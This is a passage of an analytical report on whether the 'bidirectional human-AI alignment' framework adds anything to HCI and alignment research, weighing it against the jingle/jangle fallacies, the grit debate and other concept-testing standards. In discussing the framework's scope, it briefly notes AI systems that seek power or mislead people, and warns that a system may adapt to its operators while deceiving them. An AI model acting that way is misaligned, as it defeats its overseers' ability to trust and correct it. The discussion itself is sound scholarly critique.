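# Does bidirectional human-AI alignment add anything to human-computer interaction and alignment research?

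## What bidirectional alignment says and where it came from

Bidirectional human-AI alignment is a framework for research on artificial intelligence (AI) that Hua Shen, a computer scientist now at NYU Shanghai, and a large group of co-authors proposed in 2024. In its common broad sense, "alignment" means making AI systems act in accord with human intentions and values. That task is one half of the framework. The other half is helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. Researchers had long studied many parts of this second half under other names, chiefly in human-computer interaction. This raises the question of whether the framework adds anything to either field or only puts existing work under one heading.

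### The fields it joins

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. An HCI researcher might watch nurses enter data on a ward, test a prototype interface on volunteers, or interview workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The field's best-known conference is CHI, but HCI researchers also publish at CSCW (on cooperative work), UIST (on interface software) and IUI (on intelligent interfaces). HCI is part of human-centered computing (HCC), the wider academic field that studies computing from the perspective of the people it serves or affects. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society behind CHI, lists HCI under HCC in its subject index.

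Alignment research has different origins, usually traced to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right purpose, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that purpose robustly. They publish mainly at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, at language-processing conferences such as ACL and EMNLP, in preprints, and on company sites.

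General-purpose AI brought the two fields together. A language model that takes any request has no single task its developers can check it against, so they ask people to rate or rank its answers and then train it on the results. HCI researchers know a good deal about collecting people's judgements through an interface. The people they study had also begun to use these models in their daily work.

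The two fields still treat data from people differently. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that machine-learning researchers mostly collect ratings and rankings while a model is in training, and use them as training data. HCI researchers more often watch people use a finished system, record a wider range of signals, such as sketches and location, and analyse them to learn about the people. If a user rejected a chatbot's answer, for example, machine-learning researchers would use the rejection to train the model, while HCI researchers would study it to understand the user.

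Conference organisers have noticed the overlap too. For its first decade, HCOMP was a conference series on human computation and crowdsourcing, which involve dividing work among many people online. It is now the ACM Conference on Human-AI Complementarity and Alignment (HCOMP, 2026). Its latest meeting was scheduled for 27–30 September 2026 (HCOMP, *Call for Participation*, 2026).

### Two directions and four questions

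Shen and colleagues published the framework in the NeurIPS position paper track, where authors argue for a view and need not report an experiment. They derived the framework from a review of 411 papers. The 24 authors came from HCI, natural language processing and machine learning, and worked at universities and at companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft.

The 2025 definition covers two connected processes. The AI-side direction, "Aligning AI with Humans", consists of "integrating human specifications into training, steering, and customizing AI". The stated purpose of the human-side direction, "Aligning Humans with AI", is to support human agency. People should be able to think critically when they use AI, collaborate well with it, and adapt society's approaches so that humanity gets the most benefit. Each direction has two research questions.

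On the AI side, Shen and colleagues first ask which human values researchers have studied for alignment, and how people specify those values to a system. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which has four broad groups: self-enhancement, self-transcendence, conservation and openness to change. They add a fifth group for what people want from AI as a tool, such as usability. People can express a value explicitly, by rating an answer or writing down a principle, or implicitly, through the options they discard. Developers can also simulate this feedback. One study under this question, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compares language models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of demographic groups. The gap between the models and the groups was about as wide as the one between Democrats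 and Republicans on climate change. Polls can't settle whose views a model's answers should resemble.

Developers can build values into AI through the examples they train on, the training method, or checks on the output when the model is in use. They can fit a model to the public at large or to one group. In the standard example, by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as the reward for training the first model further. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

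The framework's third question, and the first on the human side, is how people can learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. Here Shen and colleagues include research on AI literacy, explanations of a system's output, trust and reliance, and audits. They also include work on setting expectations, such as a 2019 study by Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett, who built two versions of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in email. Both versions were right only half the time, but one avoided false alarms and the other avoided misses, and people judged them very differently. Users were more accepting of the assistant when the researchers had prepared them for its imperfections. Whether that counts as progress depends on the goal. A user may accept a flawed assistant because she now knows its limits and works around them, or because someone has talked her into putting up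 with it.

The last question is how individuals and society change their behaviour in response to AI. It covers collaboration with AI as an assistant, partner or tutor, effects on education and jobs, and the reactions of regulators. It also covers an early paper by Shen and Ting-Hao Huang, from the 2020 HCOMP conference. They showed online workers images with the correct labels and asked them to guess which wrong label an image classifier had given. Some workers also saw machine-generated visual explanations of the classifier's behaviour. Those workers guessed correctly about ten percentage points less often, although developers had assumed that such explanations help.

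That experiment could fit just as well under the third question, since it tests whether people understand a system. The framework lists Santurkar's poll comparison twice, under values and under the evaluation of AI's effects on society. The four questions are more useful for examining a study than for classifying it. If someone counts papers per question to find gaps in the literature, the count will depend partly on which aspects of each paper the coders focused on.

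### From "to" to "with"

The name of the human-side direction has changed since the first version of the paper appeared in June 2024. That version called the two halves "Aligning AI to Humans" and "Aligning Humans to AI", and described the second as the study of people's cognitive and behavioural adaptation to AI. On its own, the phrase "Aligning Humans to AI" suggests that people should adapt to AI while AI stays the same, which is close to the opposite of what most people want from alignment. The 2025 definition uses "with" in both names and replaces cognitive and behavioural adaptation with agency and critical thinking. It still mentions adaptation, but of society's approach to AI rather than the individual's mind.

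The first version already included supporting people in critiquing AI as well as in adapting to it, so it was not a call for obedience. Even so, the new wording is a concession that an AI system is not a standard for people to meet and that adaptation is not good in itself.

It also gives up some of the symmetry in the word "bidirectional". On the AI side, success means that a system's behaviour matches what people specified, but people have no such specification to match. Suppose a doctor learns that a diagnostic system does badly with children and stops using it for them. She has done what the 2025 definition requires without moving towards the system at all. A defender of the framework can answer that her reliance on the system still matches its reliability, which HCI researchers call trust calibration. This is a good answer, but it means that the human side concerns accurate beliefs about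 a machine while the AI side still concerns values, so the two sides' goals differ more than the shared word "alignment" suggests.

The revision is also incomplete. In the 2025 paper, Shen and colleagues still write "Aligning Humans to AI" in the introduction and "Align Humans to AI" in a section heading, a page or two from the new wording. They still describe that direction as an investigation of cognitive and behavioural adaptation.

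### The complaint against one-way alignment

The framework is a response to earlier research, which Shen and colleagues criticise for treating alignment as "a static, one-way process". Alignment is static if developers collect people's values once, train the model and treat the job as finished, even though those values keep changing. It is one-way if only the machine is supposed to change. Shen and colleagues argue that both habits fail because of feedback loops. Their evidence includes a 2024 study by Zhuoyan Li and colleagues, in which AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they saw their own writing, so an assistant fitted to their earlier habits would have become out of date.

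The complaint is a reasonable description of common practice, of which the method of Ouyang and colleagues is a fair example, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole field. One of the three works the authors cite for the one-way view is a CHI paper about what people want from their software agents, and Michael Terry is an author of both that paper and the framework. To support the claim that the one-way view is inadequate, they cite a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues on alignment when people's preferences change and can be influenced by AI. That paper is alignment research, so at least some people in the field had already made the criticism.

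Researchers criticized one-way alignment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in the same week of April 2025. In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, written for an ICLR workshop, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) said the one-way approach "is proving insufficient". They wanted techniques, such as interactive learning and reinforcement learning, that would let systems keep adapting as the world changes. In a paper of the same title, written for an open discussion session at CHI called a special interest group, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) described existing research as "AI-centered, static, and unidirectional" and proposed a shared platform for the disciplines.

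A year later, the organisers proposed a workshop for CHI 2026. In their proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) also complained that the voice of HCI had been "notably absent" while AI researchers ran more and more alignment workshops of their own. They reported more than 100 submissions to the ICLR workshop, more than 100 people in a full room at CHI, and over 250 members in an online discussion group. The organisers' own figures are good evidence that people wanted somewhere to meet, but they have little bearing on whether the framework is sound. The proposal had four themes: which values should guide alignment, which interfaces let people steer AI, how to evaluate the results, and how people and AI change together over time. Under evaluation, the organisers still listed how to measure bidirectional alignment as an open question.

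Later events have drawn in researchers whose main concern is the danger from advanced AI. On 2 December 2025, Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) gave a NeurIPS tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment*, with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety. The last of its four parts was on "AI Safety & Extreme Risks". The panel included Eric Gilbert, an HCI researcher who had argued in 2024 that alignment is a form of human-centered computing.

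Shen, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) give the programme for the next event, the *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*, scheduled for 11 December 2026. NeurIPS (2026) lists it among the 48 workshops accepted for Sydney. Bengio is one of the organisers. The title drops the word "bidirectional" but keeps both charges, since "dynamic" is the opposite of "static" and "coupled" of "one-way". Shen, the framework's lead author, and Gilbert, a natural critic of it, co-wrote one of the papers on the programme.

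### What is in dispute

The first disagreement is about integration. Shen and colleagues hold that the lack of a shared understanding of "alignment" limits progress and keeps disciplines from working together, and that a common framework would help. *SPEAR*, an October 2026 paper on how people and AI agents can align through interaction, takes up a similar idea, arguing that "interaction design mechanisms can be understood as alignment mechanisms". It argues that current training methods reduce people to a source of labels and rankings, whereas HCI treats them as collaborators who also change. If that is right, researchers who train models should find something usable in the HCI half of the framework, and HCI researchers should find something usable in the alignment half. Describing the two literatures together is not enough to integrate them; researchers in one field would have to do something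 differently because of the other.

HCI researchers will first suspect that bidirectional alignment is a new label for old work. Explanation, appropriate trust, user training and the effect of tools on work were HCI topics before anyone called them alignment. *SPEAR* itself cites a 1985 article from the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*. The framework could still add something, since the systems are new and some old findings may not hold for them. But Shen and colleagues built it by sorting existing papers, so its supporters need to show what it contains beyond the sorting.

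People who work on the dangers of advanced AI are more likely to worry that the term "alignment" is being stretched. Many of them use it narrowly to mean intent alignment, or whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants. If courses in AI literacy and studies of job losses also count as alignment, a laboratory or a government can announce a large alignment programme that does nothing about intent alignment. The 2025 paper does discuss AI systems that seek power or mislead people, and its recommendations include override mechanisms and tools for checking whether a system is honest. But those passages belong to a section on safeguarding "co-adaptation", the process in which people and AI change to suit each other, and a system may adapt very well to its operators while deceiving them.

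## What it takes for a new framework to add something

Some supporters value bidirectional alignment because it joins two literatures, while some critics call it a new label for old work. These claims alone don't conflict, because the supporters mean the connections between results and the critics mean the results themselves.

A framework can add to a field in at least four ways, and it may do well on one and badly on the rest. It can contain a new claim. It can connect known results so that one bears on another, as when a finding about users gives developers a reason to train a model differently. It can lead to testable predictions that older ideas did not already imply. It can also lead to new methods, such as a measure, an experimental design or a training procedure.

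A framework can add something just by organizing what is already known. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869 listed elements that chemists already knew, but the arrangement had gaps, and in 1871 he used the elements around one gap to predict the properties of a missing element. A French chemist discovered gallium in 1875, and it closely matched the prediction. Shen and colleagues built bidirectional alignment out of existing papers, but that isn't an objection to it unless a critic can also show that nothing follows from the arrangement.

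New terms also have drawbacks. People have to learn them, and they can blur distinctions that the old terms kept, so a framework may connect two fields yet make both harder to think about. Social scientists have worried about this for a century. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) calls on work psychologists to stop introducing constructs, their word for the qualities and processes they infer from data, until the field has greatly reduced the number of needless ones.

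### Two names for one thing

The usual term for a mistaken relabelling, the "jangle" fallacy, comes from educational testing. In the 1920s, American educators often compared pupils' scores on achievement tests, which covered school subjects, with their scores on intelligence tests. Truman Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same. He used "jangle" for the fallacy of taking two things to be different because they have different names, as people did with achievement and intelligence.

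The opposite mistake, the "jingle" fallacy, is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. Kelley traced the term to a Professor Aikins, whom the psychologist Edward Thorndike had quoted in 1904, and repeated Thorndike's example. People discuss "the college student" as if it were one kind of person, although the term covers full-time and part-time students, new arrivals and graduates.

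The jangle fallacy could lead schools to misjudge children. Educators divided a pupil's "achievement age" by her "mental age" to see how her schoolwork compared with her ability. But if two tests measure nearly the same thing, much of the difference between a pupil's scores is error. Kelley thought that a ratio of 140 probably reflected a true ratio between 110 and 120. He accepted that a few pupils do differ on the two tests, and that a special skill such as music can be quite separate from general intelligence. But he objected to people relying on a difference without checking that it lay in the 10 per cent that the tests did not share.

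Critics can bring both charges against bidirectional alignment. "Aligning humans with AI" may be a jangle, a second name for parts of HCI. Calling both halves "alignment" may also be a jingle, because it suggests that a user's accurate beliefs about a machine and the machine's good behaviour are the same achievement.

### How psychologists tested grit

Psychologists have tested in detail the charge that "grit" is a new label for an old trait. Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced grit in 2007, defining it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Their questionnaire had two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. Grit became popular with the press and education policymakers. Critics said it was only conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, productive and responsible, which is one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality.

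In such a case, researchers need to check whether people's scores on the new scale differ from their scores on the old one, and whether adding the new scale to the old one improves predictions of something that matters, such as grades.

In *Much ado about grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) pooled 88 samples with a total of 66,807 people. Grit and conscientiousness had a correlation of .84, which means they shared about 70 per cent of their variation (.84 squared). But perseverance still helped to predict academic performance after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness.

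In *New wine in an old bottle*, Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020) cited that .84 and compared the parts of each trait in a sample of 1,244 people. The correlations among the parts ranged from .41 to .94. Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, one of the three parts of conscientiousness on their questionnaire, but consistency of interest seemed to capture something that conscientiousness left out.

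Together, the two studies weaken the case that grit adds something new. Perseverance, the part of grit that predicts grades, is nearly the same as something psychologists already measured, and the part that looks new did not improve the prediction of academic performance in the 2017 analysis. Perseverance may predict grades better than a general conscientiousness score only because the general score also includes traits like tidiness, which probably matter less for grades.

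Some evidence also supports grit. In *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (2019), Clemens Lechner and colleagues separated grit statistically from conscientiousness and found that it was still associated with higher income and more overtime. They measured conscientiousness with only three questions, but considered this a hard test for grit because the questions leaned towards industriousness, the part of conscientiousness closest to grit. A sceptic could reply that three questions miss much of conscientiousness, and that the grit scale may have measured what they missed. Ponnock and colleagues (2020) concluded that grit and conscientiousness "are not unique constructs".

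Psychologists still disagree about grit, but the debate has become more useful because they can now argue about which part of grit predicts which outcome, rather than whether grit is really conscientiousness.

Nobody can do the same for bidirectional alignment yet, because it has no agreed measure. A rough substitute would be to give HCI researchers a set of studies about people and AI, with the titles and keywords removed, and ask them which ones belong to the human side of alignment. If they could not agree, the label would not mark a difference they can see.

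### Wider or only vaguer

A term can also lose meaning as people apply it to more cases. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, saw this happen when political scientists began using words from Western politics to compare states all over the world. He drew on logic, where a word's extension is the set of things it applies to and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply.

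Scholars can legitimately widen a concept by dropping some of its properties and keeping the rest precise. Sartori described this as climbing a ladder of abstraction. "Civil service" fits only societies with a modern state. "Administration" fits more of them, and "staff", a term from the sociologist Max Weber, fits societies with no formal government at all. Each step up the ladder covers more cases with fewer properties, but the remaining properties are still definite. Conceptual stretching means applying a word to more cases by letting its properties become vague instead of dropping any. The word then seems as informative as before, but nobody can tell exactly what it means.

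Sartori tested a concept by asking what it excludes. In the "group theory" of politics, popular in the 1950s, no one explained what a group was not, so researchers found groups everywhere. They still did much empirical work, but Sartori thought that they were guided by concrete ideas of their own, and that the theory was too vague to fit what they found. He considered such words useful only as "chapter headings". His later paper *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991) calls categories that lump unlike things together "cat-dogs", and argues that attempts to find general laws about them fail because they don't correspond to any real kind of thing.

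Supporters could reasonably widen "alignment" by dropping the condition that the AI system is what has to change, as long as they keep a definite property, for instance that the work narrows the gap between what people want or expect from a system and what it does. Some research on people and AI would then fall outside the term, such as a study that only timed programmers with and without an AI assistant. If supporters cannot name any research on people and AI that falls outside it, the term can still be used to organise a survey, but not to test a claim.

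Sartori's rule can be too strict, because scholars who give up a category whenever a new case lacks one of its properties will lose some useful ones. Members of a category can resemble one another in overlapping ways, and researchers can still learn from comparing them as long as they say which resemblance they rely on.

### What becomes of umbrella terms

*Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police* (Hirsch and Levin, 1999) examines what happens over time to "umbrella constructs", broad concepts that cover a diverse set of phenomena. Its main case is "organizational effectiveness", once a leading topic in the study of organisations. Researchers were excited about the concept at first. Then others with a narrower outlook, whom Hirsch and Levin called the "validity police", challenged it. Its defenders tried to organise it with typologies, but it finally collapsed. Work on its components continued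 to thrive, and some scholars went on to study organisational "performance", which was nearly the same concept under another name.

Hirsch and Levin proposed that umbrella constructs appear most often in fields without an agreed theory, that they fall out of use sooner than their component parts, and that they are easier to challenge when practitioners don't support them. They also thought that some might become coherent or remain controversial permanently. They developed this model mainly from one case, so it is more useful as a list of things to watch for than as a forecast.

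Bidirectional alignment fits the early part of the story fairly well. Alignment researchers have no agreed theory, and attendance at the framework's events suggests excitement. One difference is that Shen and colleagues had a typology, the four research questions, from the beginning, rather than producing one in response to criticism. The next question is whether anyone needs the whole framework. If one team studies trust calibration, another trains reward models, and neither can use the other's results, both could continue their work under the existing names.

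### More than one heading

The philosopher Philip Kitcher described a demanding kind of integration in "Explanatory Unification" (1981). On his account, scientists unify a subject when they can derive conclusions about many different phenomena by reusing a few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, a physicist using Newton's laws of motion fills in the forces on a body and works out its path in the same way whether the body is a planet, a comet or a cannonball.

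A pattern must limit what can fill its blanks. Kitcher's example of a pattern that fails is that God wants something to be the case, whatever God wants is the case, and therefore it is the case. A person can derive any fact this way, so the pattern unifies nothing.

"People and AI change each other, so we should study both" has a similar weakness, because it fits a tutoring system, a spam filter and a weather app equally well. A more restrictive pattern of argument would name a mechanism. For example, suppose users' taste moves towards a writing assistant's style, and the developer then retrains the assistant on the text they accept. Retraining should push the style further in the same direction. The same argument might apply to a video recommender and its viewers, and it could turn out to be wrong in either case. Someone may have made this argument before, which would count against the framework's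 claim to offer new content but not against its claim to integrate existing work.

Kitcher was writing about explanation in science, but a framework for organising research may not need to explain anything. It is fairer to apply the looser standard, that one field's results change practice in the other. In Shen and Huang's experiment, visual explanations made workers worse at guessing a classifier's mistakes. That result could meet the standard, because an alignment researcher who planned to show such explanations to the people rating a model's answers would have a reason to test first whether the explanations made the ratings worse.

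### Evidence for and against the framework

Kelley, Sartori, Hirsch and Levin, and Kitcher were not writing about AI. This report extends their ideas to bidirectional alignment, and none of them is responsible for the standards below.

| Test | Evidence for the framework | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New content | A claim in its texts that earlier HCI and alignment research did not contain in any wording | Older works that make each of its claims in other words |
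| Integration | Researchers in one field change a method or a conclusion because of a result from the other | The two literatures sit under one heading and go on separately |
| New predictions | Someone uses the framework to forecast a result that older models did not imply, and the forecast could have failed | Its forecasts fit any outcome, or follow just as well from older models |
| New methods | A measure or procedure covers both directions and catches something that separate tests miss | Familiar user studies and training methods appear under a new title |
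| Clarity, the possible cost | Supporters say what alignment excludes and which direction a result concerns | People take progress on one side for progress on the other |

People are most likely to misread the evidence when testing for integration. Researchers can, for example, cite the other field in an introduction without using any of its results. It would be more informative to know what they would have done without the framework, but outsiders can rarely observe this. Outsiders can check whether anything in a paper's methods section depends on a result from the other field.

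A new framework's predictions take time to confirm. Kitcher noted that Darwin won people over by showing what evolutionary explanations would look like, although he could complete few of them in detail. The framework dates only from 2024, so a lack of confirmed predictions is weak evidence against it. It would be more serious if the framework made no predictions that could fail, because writing one down doesn't take years.

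Critics also have a burden of proof. An HCI researcher who says the framework is old work renamed has to cite earlier work that makes the same claim, not just a 1985 article on the same topic. If the claim is about how people behave with computers, someone also has to check that it still holds for current systems.

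## Whether the framework brings scattered research together

Researchers in different fields can work on the same problem for years without noticing, because they use different words for it. A machine-learning researcher who wants to know how well people can check a model's answers might search for "oversight" and miss a helpful HCI study of "reliance". If this happens often in alignment, a framework that puts the two literatures side by side could prevent a lot of wasted effort, even if it included no new studies.

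In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the first version of the framework paper, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) offered their categories as a "shared vocabulary" for alignment researchers in different disciplines. They had some evidence that researchers needed one. When they listed the values that earlier papers had studied, they found that some authors wrote "capability" where others wrote "competence", and that some measured bias where others measured fairness.

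They also found that researchers used "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably for what an AI system should align with. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they separated six possible goals. If a smoker asks a shopping assistant to order cigarettes every week, an assistant aligned with her instructions places the order, while one aligned with her interests might try to talk her out of it. Two teams could report success at "alignment" after rewarding opposite behaviour, so it helps if they state which goal they mean.

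The shared vocabulary also merges some concepts that researchers should keep apart. The 2024 paper sorts 69 example values into 12 types, and one of its entries is "Collectivism / Individualism", which are opposites. Another entry combines accuracy and productivity, although an accurate system can still slow its users down. These groupings do little harm if a reader only wants to find papers, since someone looking for work on fairness will also want the papers on bias. But it would be a mistake to combine the results of those papers as if they had measured the same thing.

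### How the review chose its papers

Shen and colleagues followed PRISMA, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews. They started with 34,213 records, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024. Their main sources were the HCI conferences CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI; the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, with the companion series Findings; and the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They left out workshop papers but added some preprints, papers from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and related work they came across. Their list doesn't include ICML, another large machine-learning conference, although one of the framework's main examples, Santurkar's comparison of language models with opinion polls, appeared there.

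Next, they kept papers with at least one keyword in the title or abstract. "Align" and "alignment" are one of twelve keyword groups. Other groups include "trust", "explain", "visualize", "feedback", "interact", "evaluate" and "fairness". This step left 2,136 papers, or about 6 per cent of the records.

That number is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the keywords also include "model", "algorithm" and "user", and very few machine-learning abstracts contain none of these. The team probably used a stricter rule than they described, such as requiring words from several groups. Another team could not repeat the search from the published account.

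The reviewers then kept any paper that might help answer one of six questions. Four were about values: which ones researchers had aligned models with, how they had quantified them, how they had built them into AI, and how they had adapted AI to groups with different values. Another was about how studies had improved people's understanding and evaluation of alignment. The remaining question was about designing interfaces for human-AI collaboration and didn't mention values or alignment.

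They also had a long list of exclusions:

- other technical uses of "alignment", such as matching words across languages
- systems based on speech, video or images alone
- games, wearable devices, self-driving cars and physical robots
- interaction for accessibility
- art, design and emotion
- language-processing papers on one traditional task, such as translation
- studies with no interaction between people and AI, which removes some research on what AI systems are trying to do

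This step left 411 papers, or 1.2 per cent of the original records. Some of the exclusions are awkward for a framework about fitting AI and people to each other. Accessibility researchers, for example, work on systems that fail people the designers did not have in mind. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that their filtering had limits, but argued that their categories would extend to other kinds of AI. They also made exceptions, such as Shen and Huang's experiment, which used an image classifier and is part of their evidence for the two-way view.

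### What the keywords build in

The papers on the human side include *Understanding the effect of accuracy on trust in machine learning models*, a 2019 CHI study by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach. Its title matches several of the search keywords but does not mention alignment. Shen and colleagues classed the study as part of "aligning humans with AI". Reviewers who search for papers on trust and then file them under alignment will find that alignment research has a human side, so part of the framework's unity comes from the search.

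A supporter can reasonably reply that if two fields use different words for one problem, a search for "alignment" alone would miss the papers most worth finding. I think that justifies a broad search to collect candidate papers, but the search can't also be the evidence that they belong together. To show that they do, results from one group would have to matter to researchers in the other.

The review also didn't test whether the fields had missed each other's results. The coders recorded what each paper was about, but not whose work it cited. Shen and colleagues could check this with the 411 papers they already have, by counting how often the HCI papers cite the machine-learning ones and vice versa, and comparing those counts with citations within each field. Frequent citation across fields would mean the literature was less scattered than they suppose. If such citations were rare, they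 could look for findings that one field had overlooked.

### The gaps it found

After the team settled the framework, two authors independently marked which of its "dimensions" each paper investigated. Dimensions, such as AI literacy and implicit feedback, are subdivisions of the four research questions. The team then counted the papers in each dimension.

On the AI side, most papers relied on explicit feedback, such as ratings, and few used implicit or simulated feedback. Researchers usually built values into models during training, and less often let people adjust a model while using it. They evaluated models automatically much more often than they involved people.

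On the human side, many papers were about explaining an AI system's decisions to its users. Far fewer were about AI literacy, the general skills people need to understand, use and criticise AI. Most studies of collaboration assumed the AI system was an assistant less capable than its user. Shen and colleagues also wanted more work on ethical audits and on AI's effects on society.

These are gaps in what computer scientists published at a small set of conferences. Education researchers who study AI literacy, and sociologists or economists who study AI's effects on society, mostly publish elsewhere. Shen and colleagues say they concentrated on computing. The search also ended in January 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to what researchers neglect now.

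The comparison between fields is more useful for judging whether the framework brings research together. HCI researchers seldom study the ratings and rankings that developers rely on, and developers make little use of the wider range of feedback that HCI researchers collect, so each field seems to have something the other could use. For example, HCI researchers could test whether long answers or a crowded rating screen change people's ratings, and developers could use the results to improve how they collect training data.

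Different vocabularies may not be what keeps the fields apart here, however. Rankings are popular partly because they are easy to turn into a training signal. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Shen and colleagues mention, each answer has a score, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

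Developers train a reward model to give answers scores that fit the choices people made between them. In the formula that links scores to choices, if two answers have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent. A sketch, or a record of where someone was when she used an app, doesn't show which of two answers was better, so it has no obvious place in the formula. A developer could know HCI's methods well and still have no way to train on the data they produce.

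Shen and colleagues recommend work on both parts of this problem. They want designers to build interfaces that draw out people's values in more detail, and developers to find ways to convert different kinds of feedback into a form that can train a reward model. This is the framework's best candidate for real integration, because the developers would train on what the designers' interfaces collected.

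*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) covers the designers' part. It compares six interfaces for alignment and argues that good interface design and better algorithms both matter. Researchers could complete the connection by training one model on feedback from a new interface and another on ordinary rankings, spending the same amount on both, and testing which model people prefer.

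### How well the coders agreed

The counts depend on whether different people would classify the papers the same way. Shen and colleagues report a "joint probability of agreement" of 0.78, meaning the two coders made the same decision 78 per cent of the time. But two people can agree often without sharing any understanding of a label. For example, if a label is rare, both will usually decide that it doesn't apply.

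Suppose a label fits 20 per cent of papers, and each coder applies it to 20 per cent of them at random. Both will say yes to 4 per cent of the papers (0.2 × 0.2) and no to 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), so they will agree on 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. The same raw agreement can be respectable or worthless, depending on how common the label is:

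| Share of papers each coder gives the label | Agreement by chance | Kappa if the coders agree on 78 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 20 per cent | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 10 per cent | 0.82 | −0.22 |

These are illustrations, and the real kappa could be higher or lower. The published 0.78 covers the whole scheme, and the coders may have agreed more often than that on the rare labels. But a dimension counts as "underexplored" when few papers received its label, so the findings about gaps depend on the labels for which raw agreement is least informative. A separate kappa for each dimension would show which of those findings rest on reliable coding.

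The coders helped write the framework, and they tested its categories on the same papers they had used to create them. In the earlier round of coding, the team gave HCI papers to HCI specialists and the rest to specialists in language processing and machine learning. This was a sensible use of their expertise, but it meant that only Shen, who drafted the first version of the framework, coded papers across the whole collection. The categories would be more convincing if outsiders from both fields could apply them to new papers and agree on the results.

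### Are the research communities separate?

There is some independent evidence that researchers who worry about AI work in separate groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They compared AI safety, which they associate with technical control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with bias, accountability and present harms.

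They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Only 9.5 per cent of these matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. The two groups are of similar size, so choosing co-authors at random would have given roughly 50 per cent.

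That headline probably overstates the separation. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent), and the arithmetic works only if every collaborator counts as one or the other. They seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have put each one in the nearer group. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent covers only the half of authors who were least likely to have worked with people in the other field. However, an author needed only one keyword from the other list to count as mixed, so a mixed record doesn't show much involvement in both fields.

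Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics researchers depend on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few people write with many others, whatever they study. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent expected by chance, which does support the idea of a divide. Yet they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are not a close-knit group either.

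The paper's check on the language model's filtering shows how easily people confuse Cohen's kappa with the share of items on which annotators agree. The paper reports a kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators, but 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, the share of papers on which they agreed. The filter kept just over half of the papers it saw. If the same was true of the papers the annotators checked, the real kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

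The study is only indirect evidence about bidirectional alignment, because its sample includes no HCI conference such as CHI or CSCW. It also measures co-authorship, and researchers often read and use work by people they never write with. It does offer more examples of related topics with different names, such as transparency in ethics research and interpretability in safety research. Another pair is accountability in ethics research and scalable oversight in safety research, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check.

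Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between the groups are more social and institutional than intellectual. They recommend shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks and research that combines the two fields' methods, such as bias audits that use interpretability tools. If they are right, and if the same is true of HCI and alignment, a shared list of categories will not do much by itself, and meetings might do more.

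### Who has taken it up

The framework's supporters have organised such meetings, and the two in 2025, a workshop at ICLR and a session at CHI, were popular. But they took place in the same week, so few people can have attended both. Their audiences may have been separate, each interested in the topic but meeting at its own conference.

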